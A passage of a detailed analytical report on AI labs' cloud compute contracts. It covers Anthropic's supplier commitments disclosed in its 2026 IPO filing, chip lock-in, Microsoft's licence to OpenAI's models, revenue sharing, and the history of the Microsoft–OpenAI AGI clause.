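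Microsoft followed with the $30 billion Azure deal in November 2025, as tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

The registration statement showed the contracts that resulted from these announcements. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, a newsletter article (Sean, 2026), itemised the three cloud contracts from the amendment of 2 November 2026. The other rows of the table use Tom's Hardware's account of the public filing of 26 October.

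| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a material breach that Google fails to repair |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a material breach that Amazon fails to repair |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After such a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
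| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or an unrepaired material breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After missed delivery milestones or an unrepaired material breach; $34.9 billion also depends on Lambda securing a site |
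| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a material breach that AMD fails to repair |

Broadcom and AMD make chips, and Nscale and Lambda rent out Nvidia chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now includes his AI company xAI. A material breach is a failure serious enough to defeat the purpose of the contract, so a few late repairs or a brief outage would probably not free Anthropic from its promise.

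Some of these amounts changed within weeks. Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion in the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September to $114.5 billion in the public filing in October, and to $121.3 billion by 2 November. Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in the public filing, while Amazon's stayed at $110 billion throughout. The maximum for SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion in the draft to $120.5 billion in October.

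Anthropic's total also grew, from $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November to $900.9 billion in that of 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A week later, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still warned that the information was incomplete and could change. If the final prospectus gives different figures, they replace those given here.

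Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion. The further $150 billion "for Google's chips" that often appears next to this figure is the top of an estimated range, $125 billion to $150 billion, for capacity that Google and other providers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. The amount Anthropic pays will depend on how much capacity they make available.

Anthropic left this estimate out of its $895.4 billion total. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* gives $150 billion to $175 billion for all the arrangements without fixed dollar commitments, probably the estimate for Google's chips plus about $25 billion for AMD's. Anthropic has not promised a fixed amount, and part of the $150 billion may go to companies other than Google, so it can't be added to Google's minimum as a debt to Google.

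The three cloud providers together account for $276.2 billion, or 31 percent, of the $895.4 billion in contracts for computing power. Google has 13.5 percent, Amazon 12.3 percent and Microsoft 5 percent. No cloud provider now has close to the control that Microsoft had over OpenAI before 2025.

### What a shortfall costs

If Anthropic spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it must pay the difference (a "true-up" in the contracts). Mint's *Explained* points out that Anthropic would therefore still owe Amazon at least $110 billion if it cut its use of AWS.

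Suppose a laboratory has promised to spend $110 billion with a provider over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year, but spends only $8 billion in the first year. If the contract sets a minimum of $11 billion for each year, the laboratory owes another $3 billion at the end of that year and receives no computing power for it.

If the minimum applies only to the whole ten years, the laboratory owes nothing extra yet, but it must spend $102 billion over the remaining nine years, or about $11.3 billion a year. If it spends $11 billion a year instead, its ten-year total is $107 billion and it pays the $3 billion shortfall at the end. Such a contract lets a laboratory recover from one bad year, but a long decline in demand would leave it with a large final bill. Published accounts of the Amazon contract do not make clear which version applies.

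The shortfall clause also makes it hard for a competing supplier to win business. Suppose a laboratory has an annual minimum, and a competitor offers to do the missing $3 billion of work for $2 billion. If the laboratory accepts, it pays its main provider $8 billion for what it used and $3 billion for the shortfall, plus $2 billion to the competitor. That comes to $13 billion, compared with $11 billion if it had stayed, so the competitor could match the cost of staying only by doing the work for free. The clause therefore works much like exclusivity up to the minimum, although the laboratory remains free to buy elsewhere. The main provider still has to compete for each new order beyond that.

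Ending the SpaceX contract would cost Anthropic much less. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, so the required 90 days' notice would cost roughly $9 billion. But SpaceX can also end the contract with 90 days' notice, which would leave Anthropic three months to replace capacity that normally takes more than a year to arrange.

Sean pointed out that providers collect the minimum payments only as each block of capacity is ready, and that the Microsoft contract lets Anthropic cancel any block Microsoft has not delivered. The provider still has control, because it builds the data centre and sets the pace of the work. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, though this did not necessarily mean that Anthropic's blocks would be late. If a provider is late, Anthropic can refuse to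 pay for the missing capacity, but it still has to find the compute elsewhere.

A provider may also have discretion over capacity it has not promised to anyone. Reuters reported that the cloud partners' knowledge of Anthropic's prices could influence how they allocate compute. An investor that competes with Anthropic could give its own models the newest chips while still meeting every minimum in the contract. This might not breach the contract, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

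### Financing that depends on new capacity

Amazon has also agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, in three instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on a capacity milestone. Each milestone would bring Anthropic more computing power and money to help pay for it. Some of that money would return to Amazon through the cloud contract.

The sources disagree about who has to meet the milestones. NDTV Profit, describing the registration statement, says Anthropic does, while capefearadvisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, describes them as deadlines for Amazon to deliver compute. Both descriptions could fit a milestone such as a certain number of gigawatts in use, which would require Amazon to build the capacity and Anthropic to take it. If the milestones depend only on delivery, a delay by Amazon would hold up both Anthropic's compute and its financing. If they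 depend on Anthropic's use, the loan terms give Anthropic a financial incentive to choose Amazon's capacity over a competitor's.

NDTV Profit lists the $15 billion beside an option for Amazon to invest another $20 billion, on top of the $13 billion it had already invested. This probably counts the same money twice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, citing Bloomberg, says Amazon has invested about $18 billion and could invest up to $15 billion more. Both accounts total $33 billion if the $15 billion is the unused part of the $20 billion. The capefearadvisors figures also fit, since the $15 billion facility and a separate $5 billion option add up to $20 billion.

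According to capefearadvisors, the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would be May 2029. Any money Anthropic draws takes the form of convertible notes, so it would increase Amazon's financial claim on the company without giving Amazon more votes.

Broadcom and Google also lend in this way. Anthropic could draw up to $77 billion in convertible notes, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* divides into $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google's part depends on performance targets. Google's $10 billion share purchase at the listing should have reduced that part to about $10 billion.

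These loans would give the suppliers strong leverage over a company short of cash, but Anthropic now has enough that losing a $5 billion instalment would only be an inconvenience. Sean calculated that it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit at the end of September 2026. The listing and the private sale of shares then raised more than $100 billion before fees, based on figures in Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

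### Chips that tie a laboratory to a cloud

A cloud provider's chips can make it harder for a laboratory to leave, even after its contract ends. Nvidia sells its chips, called GPUs, to many cloud providers, so a laboratory that leaves one provider can rent similar chips from another. Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and offers them through its own cloud. Google designs tensor processing units, or TPUs, and has started to let other companies supply TPU capacity, but it still controls the design.

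A laboratory can copy a model's weights to any of these chips, because the weights are only numbers, but the software that makes the model run quickly is harder to move. Engineers divide the calculation among thousands of chips, write small programs called kernels to suit each chip's memory and arithmetic units, and plan how the chips exchange results. If the laboratory changes chips, its engineers must redo much of this work and check that small differences in rounding do not spoil a long training run. Until they finish, the laboratory may get less computing done per dollar, even if the new chips are just as good.

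Anthropic has made large commitments to both Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Its agreement with Amazon covers Trainium2 through Trainium4 and includes an option to buy later generations. Anthropic's dependence on TPUs extends beyond its contract with Google, because Broadcom's $161.2 billion of leases are also for TPU capacity. Together with Google's own minimum, they come to $282.5 billion, nearly a third of Anthropic's total, and much of the undelivered capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 would add to it. If TPUs fell behind competing chips, moving from Google to Broadcom would not help Anthropic.

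Anthropic has tried to limit this lock-in by writing software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. The company told investors that the system lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier. It also means that Anthropic's engineers have already done part of the work of moving Claude to other chips if a dispute with a supplier arises. A person familiar with Anthropic's strategy said the company gets more from each dollar it spends on compute this way than it would with a single supplier, according to Mediafax. That is a favourable account from someone close to the company, and Anthropic has not published how long it takes to move a large training run.

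According to the same report, however, Anthropic assigns different chips to specialised tasks such as training, research and serving customers. If most of one task runs on one kind of chip, losing that chip could do more damage than its share of total compute suggests.

Amazon also depends on Anthropic. It built its Rainier data centre campus to train and run Anthropic's models. If Anthropic stopped using it, Amazon would have to find other customers willing to adapt their software to its Trainium chips. Anthropic's minimum payments protect Amazon against part of that risk.

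### Several suppliers and several long promises

Using many suppliers has probably weakened each one's hold over Anthropic. No cloud provider accounts for more than about 14 percent of the money Anthropic has promised, and if Amazon demanded a concession in return for more capacity, Anthropic could take its next order to Google, Microsoft or a smaller company. Anthropic is also developing a plan, Anthropic Direct, under which partners provide land, power and data centre operations while Anthropic leases the compute itself. UA.News reports that the aim is to rely less on suppliers that also sell competing models, and that lease payments under the plan already come to $125.2 billion.

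Cutting off an existing supply would also be expensive for the provider. A deliberate refusal to deliver could be a material breach, which would release Anthropic from its minimum payments. Amazon and Google would also lose a large customer and reduce the value of their own shares. They therefore have more leverage over future capacity, which they have not yet promised, than over servers Anthropic already uses.

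The opposing argument is that Anthropic secured these suppliers by making long-term commitments to all of them. Its non-cancellable commitments were $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. In the September draft, commitments totaled at least $518 billion, about 80 percent of which was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic can choose where to place additional work, but it pays twice for any work it moves to another provider that takes it below the first provider's minimum. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with the position of Anthropic's customers, who can leave at any time. Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its income could fall much faster than its bills.

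Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that if his growth forecast were off by a year, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic's accounts suggest that it has time to adjust. Its payments for the next year are about equal to its annualized third-quarter revenue, and its cash covers them even before the money from the listing.

Which argument is stronger depends on whether Anthropic keeps growing. While demand exceeds its compute, Anthropic will use the capacity it has promised to buy, so the minimums cost it nothing extra, and it benefits from competition among suppliers. If demand fell for several years, it would owe money to all of them at once, and having other suppliers would not help. It would have to ask its creditors to reduce or delay the payments, and a creditor that is also an investor could ask for something in return, such as more stock, wider rights to the models or a promise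 to use only its chips.

The providers' bargaining power would be limited. Anthropic's $110 billion is about 19 percent of the AWS order backlog, by Sean's calculation, and OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog was 45 percent earlier in 2026. A provider that pushed such a customer into bankruptcy would lose much of the future revenue it had reported to shareholders.

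## Rights to use and sell the models

A cloud provider that supplies an AI lab's servers has copies of the lab's models in its data centres, but it may not use them for its own purposes unless a contract allows it. Microsoft has that permission from OpenAI. No such permission appears in published accounts of Amazon's and Google's agreements with Anthropic, although both companies run Claude on their servers and sell access to it.

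AWS hosts Claude and resells access to it through Bedrock, its service that offers AI models to business customers. When a bank sends Claude a question through Bedrock, for example, a copy of the model on AWS's servers answers it. AWS bills the bank, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. If AWS also had a licence to use and modify Claude, its engineers could retrain a copy on Amazon's own data and build an Amazon product on the result without asking Anthropic.

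A provider can also host a model without any right to resell it. When a laboratory rents servers to train its next model, the provider owns the machines that hold the weights but is not allowed to use the weights to serve customers.

A chip has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it, so the company that operates the chip is physically closer to the weights than anyone else outside the laboratory. Encryption and access controls can keep the company's staff from reading them. If an employee copied the weights anyway, the company could not openly sell the model, and the laboratory could sue for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. A licence would let the company lawfully build a business on the same copy.

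| Investor and laboratory | Licence to use and modify models | Right to sell access | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Through 2032; exclusive until April 2026 | Yes; exclusive for API access until April 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon–Anthropic | None announced | Yes, through Bedrock | Yes |
| Google–Anthropic | None announced | Yes, through Google Cloud | Yes |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | None announced | Yes, through Azure | Yes, as Anthropic takes up its Azure capacity |
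| Amazon–OpenAI | None announced | Yes, for at least one product | Yes |

### Microsoft's licence

Microsoft's licence dates from its first agreements with OpenAI in 2019 and was exclusive until April 2026. Exclusivity stopped OpenAI from giving the same rights to another company, such as Amazon, but OpenAI could still use its own models. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot could therefore run on the same technology and compete for the same office workers.

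The agreement of 28 October 2025 between Microsoft and OpenAI set separate terms for OpenAI's research methods and its finished models. In a joint announcement on Microsoft's blog, they defined "research IP" (intellectual property) as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft's rights to these methods were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been reached, whichever came first.

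Research IP does not include a model's architecture (the design of its network), its weights, the inference code that runs the finished model, or the fine-tuning code that adjusts it through further training. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these and to OpenAI's data centre technology. Its rights to models and products run through 2032 but no longer cover any consumer devices that OpenAI makes.

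Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called the licence royalty-free. Microsoft kept all its own rights to use the models but can no longer stop competitors from getting the same rights, so OpenAI could now license its weights to Amazon or Google.

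### What Microsoft can do without OpenAI

Microsoft can use the weights and the inference code to run an OpenAI model on its own servers and sell access to it. Microsoft does not need OpenAI's staff or machines to do this, so OpenAI could not shut down Copilot by switching off a service. Microsoft can also use the fine-tuning code to adapt the model to a task such as programming, or to loosen restrictions that OpenAI trained into it.

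Microsoft can also learn from the architecture. FTC staff noted that a more efficient architecture can give a cloud provider better results for the same cost, which would help Microsoft develop its own models. Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

Building OpenAI's next model is much harder than fine-tuning an existing one, because it requires a long training run from scratch, suitable data and many methods that OpenAI has never published. The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to those methods only for a limited time, and its public text does not mention training data.

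Nadella made a much stronger claim in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, the computing power and the data. He was talking about an earlier contract. He was also speaking during a crisis that worried Microsoft's customers, and he was hoping to hire Altman.

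Nadella was probably right about the legal position, but a right to use a method is of little use to engineers who don't know how it works. One company in the FTC study called employees placed inside its partner "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. If that was also true of Microsoft and OpenAI, Nadella's claim depended on hiring many of OpenAI's researchers.

The licence therefore protects Microsoft best against a sudden interruption. If OpenAI failed or refused to cooperate, Microsoft could keep selling the models it already had. But those models would lose value as competitors released better ones, and Microsoft would need its own researchers or another laboratory to develop replacements.

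### What the public terms leave out

The October announcement is least clear about models that OpenAI has not released. It lists models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. The next sentence, which begins "Beyond that", excludes weights from research IP. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who summarised the deal, found the distinction between research IP and other IP unclear.

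The most natural reading is that an internal model, including its weights, counts as research IP. Microsoft's right to such a model would then end by 2030, two years before its right to released models. But weights may never count as research IP, in which case Microsoft could claim an internal model's weights through 2032. The extra time could be valuable, because a laboratory may use its strongest model to speed up its own research for months before selling access, or may never sell access.

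The April announcement does not mention research IP. It describes an amendment to the existing contract, so the October research terms probably still apply, and they would now end in 2030 because the AGI clause has been removed. But the companies could have changed these terms without announcing it.

Neither announcement says when OpenAI must hand over a new model. This mattered less when OpenAI trained everything on Azure, because the weights were already on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI can now train a model on Oracle's or Amazon's servers, and Microsoft then needs OpenAI to deliver a copy. OpenAI has a practical reason to deliver a released model, because Microsoft can't sell it on Azure without a copy, but it has no such reason to deliver a model it keeps internal.

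The safety conditions are also unclear. The April text does not mention the "safety guardrails" that the October terms required for models built after AGI. The public terms do not show whether OpenAI can test a model that Microsoft has modified, or stop Microsoft from releasing it.

Sublicensing would let Microsoft pass its rights to someone else. When Microsoft sells access through Azure, the weights stay in its data centres and it can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. A bank or a government might prefer to run its own copy in its own building. OpenAI and Microsoft could not reliably recall such a copy, so a careful contract would restrict this kind of sublicensing. The companies have not said in the announcements whether their contract does.

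They also do not explain what happens after 2032. Microsoft may have to stop using the models then, or it may only lose the right to use models developed later. If it had to stop, it would need to replace the models in all its products by then or negotiate a new licence, so OpenAI would have considerable bargaining power in the last years of the contract.

### Who may sell OpenAI's models

Microsoft's exclusive right to resell OpenAI's tools was separate from its licence. Under the terms before the restructuring, only Microsoft could resell them, through Azure, according to RCR Wireless News' *Microsoft, OpenAI sign deal to enable restructuring* (2025). A company that kept its data with AWS could not buy OpenAI's models from AWS.

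The October 2025 agreement only partly relaxed this. OpenAI's API products stayed exclusive to Azure, even those it developed with another company. OpenAI could put its other products on any cloud and sell API access to US national security customers on whichever cloud they used.

The distinction between API products and other products became important in February 2026, when OpenAI made AWS the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage teams of AI agents (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Frontier is a product in itself, but it has to call a model many times to do its work, so Microsoft and OpenAI could reasonably disagree about whether the Azure restriction applied. They said in a joint statement that the October terms had not changed.

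The April 2026 amendment removed the problem by letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that Microsoft's concern about the AWS plan prompted the negotiations.

Microsoft kept the right to have OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this lets OpenAI launch a product elsewhere first only if Microsoft both cannot support it and has decided not to. If Microsoft cannot support it yet but wants to, OpenAI might have to wait.

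The value of this right depends on how long the head start lasts, which the announcement does not specify. A month could attract customers who want the newest model, while an hour would be worth almost nothing. It is also unclear how the right fits with Amazon's exclusive role in selling Frontier.

OpenAI probably lost some business because of the old restriction. Windows Central quotes a leaked OpenAI memo, written shortly before the amendment, that described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering". An optimistic internal memo is weak evidence of sales, but this one suggests that OpenAI's managers thought many customers would rather buy through Amazon.

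The FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships they studied effectively required the laboratory to offer models on its partner's cloud that were as good as those it sold directly. The laboratory could not release a new model on its own service first, or attract customers to its own API with a much better version. The staff did not name the partnership.

### What OpenAI still pays Microsoft

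Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, even from customers who never use Azure. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) cites market watchers who put that share at about a fifth. The Decoder reported that, until April 2026, Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. The amendment ended Microsoft's payments, but OpenAI's continue through 2030 at the same percentage, now subject to a total cap.

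The table shows who would receive the money if a customer spent $100 on OpenAI's models. It excludes computing costs and assumes that OpenAI owed no share on the money it received from Microsoft.

| Period | Customer buys from OpenAI | Customer buys from Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 amendment | OpenAI $80, Microsoft $20 | OpenAI $20, Microsoft $80 |
| Since the amendment, until the payments end | OpenAI $80, Microsoft $20 | Microsoft $100 |
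| After the payments end | OpenAI $100 | Microsoft $100 |

OpenAI used to receive money from every sale of its models on Azure, but it now appears to receive nothing. It therefore has a stronger reason to persuade Azure's customers to buy from it directly or through another cloud. Microsoft earns more if those customers stay with Azure, although it also has to pay for the computing power to serve them.

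A share of revenue costs OpenAI more than the same share of profit would. If OpenAI spends $75 on computing and staff to provide $100 of services, it has $25 left, and a 20 percent revenue share takes $20 of that. Mawson names the payments, along with thin margins and continuing losses, as problems for OpenAI's planned stock market listing.

The cap limits this cost, but neither company has published its size. TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls it unspecified. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reports, gives $38 billion. If OpenAI pays 20 percent of its sales, it would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales.

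The percentage and the size of the cap used in this calculation come from press reports. The companies have confirmed only that the percentage stayed the same and that a cap exists. They have not said whether payments made before the amendment count towards the cap. If OpenAI had already paid $6 billion and that money counted, it would have $32 billion left to pay, and the payments would stop after another $160 billion of sales.

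If only payments since April 2026 count toward the cap, OpenAI would reach it before the end of 2030 with average sales above about $41 billion a year. It would finish paying in early 2028 if sales averaged $100 billion a year, but at $30 billion it would pay about $28 billion by the end of 2030 and never reach the cap.

The payments do not let Microsoft tell OpenAI what to do, but they give it a reason to accept OpenAI's sales through Amazon and Google, because it earns a share of those sales. That reason disappears once OpenAI reaches the cap, though Microsoft would still benefit as a shareholder.

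### Amazon's and Google's rights to Claude

When Amazon first invested in Anthropic, in September 2023, the companies said that Amazon and its customers would get preferred access to Anthropic's technology, Salzburger Nachrichten reported. Amazon's second $4 billion, in November 2024, gave AWS customers early access to a service for fine-tuning Claude on their own data, according to Investor.bg's *Amazon ще инвестира още 4 млрд. долара в Anthropic*. Amazon itself had early access to Claude's ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic had introduced a month before.

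Fine-tuning a model through a cloud service differs from holding a licence to modify it. An insurance company could supply thousands of past claims, and the service would produce a version of Claude that handles similar claims better. The insurer could use that version through the cloud but would normally not receive the weights, so it could not move the model to another provider. Anthropic could still decide which versions of Claude were available for fine-tuning.

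Early access can help Amazon win customers, but that advantage ends when everyone else gets the same feature. Google Cloud and Azure now also sell Claude, so Amazon has no general exclusivity. The published terms do not show whether Amazon still has any preferred access.

Amazon can also put Claude in its own products. The FTC staff cited a report from August 2024 that Amazon was turning to Claude for its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon would need Anthropic's permission for this but not a licence to the weights, because Alexa could send questions to Claude as any other customer's software does.

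Coverage of Anthropic's registration statement describes investments, cloud contracts and sales through the cloud providers in detail, but mentions no licence that would let Amazon or Google keep or modify Claude's weights. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to describe a right as broad as Microsoft's, because it would matter greatly to anyone buying the company's shares.

The FTC study shows that at least one investor besides Microsoft had access to its partner's technology. "Multiple" partnerships gave the cloud provider access to some of the laboratory's core technologies, among which the staff counted models, training methods and source code. In certain cases the provider could test the technology or use it commercially. Two of the three partnerships studied were Anthropic's, so Amazon, Google or both must have had some access by September 2024. The published text does not specify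 which, or whether the access included weights.

An investor can also benefit from a laboratory's model by training its own model on many of the stronger model's answers, so that it learns to give similar ones. The investor can do this without the weights, but it needs permission because laboratories generally forbid customers to train models on the answers. One cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own on them, because it thought they "could both accelerate our development efforts" and show the value of better training data.

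Another provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The FTC staff anonymised both companies, so neither plan is evidence about Amazon or Google in particular.

### What the cloud providers earn and learn from selling Claude

Cloud providers brought in 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The 2025 figure covers sales through Amazon and Google. The 2026 figure also includes Microsoft but is only one point higher.

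Anthropic's revenue through the three clouds grew much faster in dollars than as a share of its total revenue. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's total revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, so about $7.8 billion came through the clouds, compared with $2.16 billion in all of 2025.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on its 2025 cloud sales, an average of 16 cents per dollar. Anthropic counts the fees as an expense instead of subtracting them from its revenue, so its reported sales include money that the cloud providers keep.

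The fees seem to have risen sharply in 2026. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' summary describes the whole $3.2 billion as fees, but its article attributes only a $2.7 billion increase to payments to channel partners, the companies that sell Claude for Anthropic.

If the three cloud providers received all of those payments, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar of their sales. The actual figure is probably lower, because the payments also went to other companies. But the fee could have stayed at 16 cents only if more than half of the money went to those companies. It seems more likely that the average fee rose, though the published totals aren't enough to prove it.

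A cloud provider earns these fees only when it makes the sale, whereas OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue from customers OpenAI finds itself. The fees came to less than 8 percent of Anthropic's total revenue in 2025. Press reports cited by the FTC staff suggested that all three partnerships included some revenue sharing, so Amazon and Google may also have had a claim on Anthropic's other sales.

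Because the cloud provider bills customers for Claude, it knows who they are and how much they spend. The FTC study shows that at least one investor also received customer numbers for its partner's own API and looked at weekly revenue trends. One contract required the laboratory to share financial and performance information. A provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what AI companies would need from data centres.

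A cloud provider could use this information to compete with Anthropic. If it sees many banks moving to Claude, it could offer them a discount on its own model or build the feature they are paying Anthropic for. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models. These companies could do this without breaking a promise to sell Claude, for example by listing their own model first or including it in a larger discount.

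Anthropic can sell through three competing clouds as well as directly, which limits what any one of them can demand. A customer who objects to AWS's price can buy the same model from Google or Anthropic. But many large companies keep their data with one provider and have promised to spend money there, so some may find it easier to change models than clouds.

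## The AGI clause from 2019 to its removal in 2026

From 2019 until April 2026, the artificial general intelligence (AGI) clause made Microsoft's rights depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the original terms, OpenAI licensed its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft but excluded AGI itself, so that the board of OpenAI's non-profit would decide what to do with it.

The AGI clause was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, which cites the New York Times. Thomas Maxwell's *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* (2024) gives a broader reason, that full access to OpenAI's technology could concentrate too much power in Microsoft. An end date alone would not have prevented this, because OpenAI could have reached AGI before the licence expired.

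### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it said it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from the 2019 announcement onwards.

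The 2019 contract uses almost the same definition. The 36-page agreement became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's board decided whether a system met the definition, and that OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access if one did.

Reports differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison writes that all of its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's future products. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits the narrower account better, because a model built before AGI would still be pre-AGI technology afterwards. On that account, Copilot could have kept running on older models while competitors overtook them. On the broader account,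 Microsoft would have had to remove OpenAI's models from its products.

### 2023: a profit test

The January 2023 agreement added a financial condition, often called "sufficient AGI". The Information reported in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition applied in addition to the old definition, so a system had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to earn that amount.

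The $100 billion was a total profit over many years. It came from the cap that OpenAI put on its investors' returns in 2019, under which any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted at the time that the cap would constrain anyone. In an email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, she noted that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

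OpenAI was a long way from such profits. It expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and to make its first annual profit in 2029. If it earned $10 billion in 2029, doubled its profit every year, and could count every dollar towards the test, it would have earned $70 billion by the end of 2031 and $150 billion by the end of 2032. Microsoft's licence at that time ran only to 2030, so it would have expired before OpenAI earned the full amount.

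The wording reported by The Information required only that OpenAI's systems have the "ability" to generate the profit, though some summaries, including heise online's, say that OpenAI had to generate it. OpenAI could therefore have met the test sooner. Its board might have relied on a forecast, and Microsoft would have had to argue that the forecast was wrong.

Windows Central reported that by mid-2025 Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early. That worry would make little sense if OpenAI first had to earn $100 billion in profit. Either a forecast of that profit was enough, or the profit test protected only some of Microsoft's rights and the board could still end others by itself. The published accounts do not settle which. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which would have greatly reduced the clause's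 effect on the licence.

The Decoder wrote that Microsoft was also barred from pursuing AGI, alone or with partners, until 2030. OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now" do so, but they have not published the earlier wording or said when the restriction began. Under the restriction and the AGI clause together, Microsoft could have lost OpenAI's most advanced system while its contract still stopped it from developing a replacement.

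### October 2025: an expert panel

The agreement of 28 October 2025 took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how many there would be, what test they would apply or how long they could take. The announced process began only if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. If Microsoft thought OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it, the published terms gave Microsoft no way to ask the panel for a ruling.

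Microsoft would have lost much less from a finding of AGI than before. It would have kept its rights to models and products, including models made after AGI, subject to the undefined "safety guardrails". It would have lost its exclusivity over the licence and API sales, any further revenue share, and its rights to research methods if they had not already ended in 2030. OpenAI would still have had to pay what it already owed, but could have done so over a longer period.

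The agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, but any models it developed for that purpose using OpenAI's technology would be subject to "compute thresholds" until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI said these thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. They probably capped the size of Microsoft's training runs, but the companies did not publish the limit or what would happen if Microsoft exceeded it.

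Suppose the leading laboratories trained on 200,000 chips in late 2025 and the threshold was one million. Microsoft could have built a training system four times as large as theirs without reaching the limit. If the largest systems doubled in size every year, they would have passed the threshold in just over two years. A limit like this would have restricted Microsoft only later, although The Decoder called the thresholds strict.

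The threshold's effect would also have depended on what it measured. If it counted the chips in use, Microsoft could have trained on half as many chips for twice as long and done the same amount of computation. A limit on total computation would have prevented that workaround.

### April 2026: payments and licence separate from AGI

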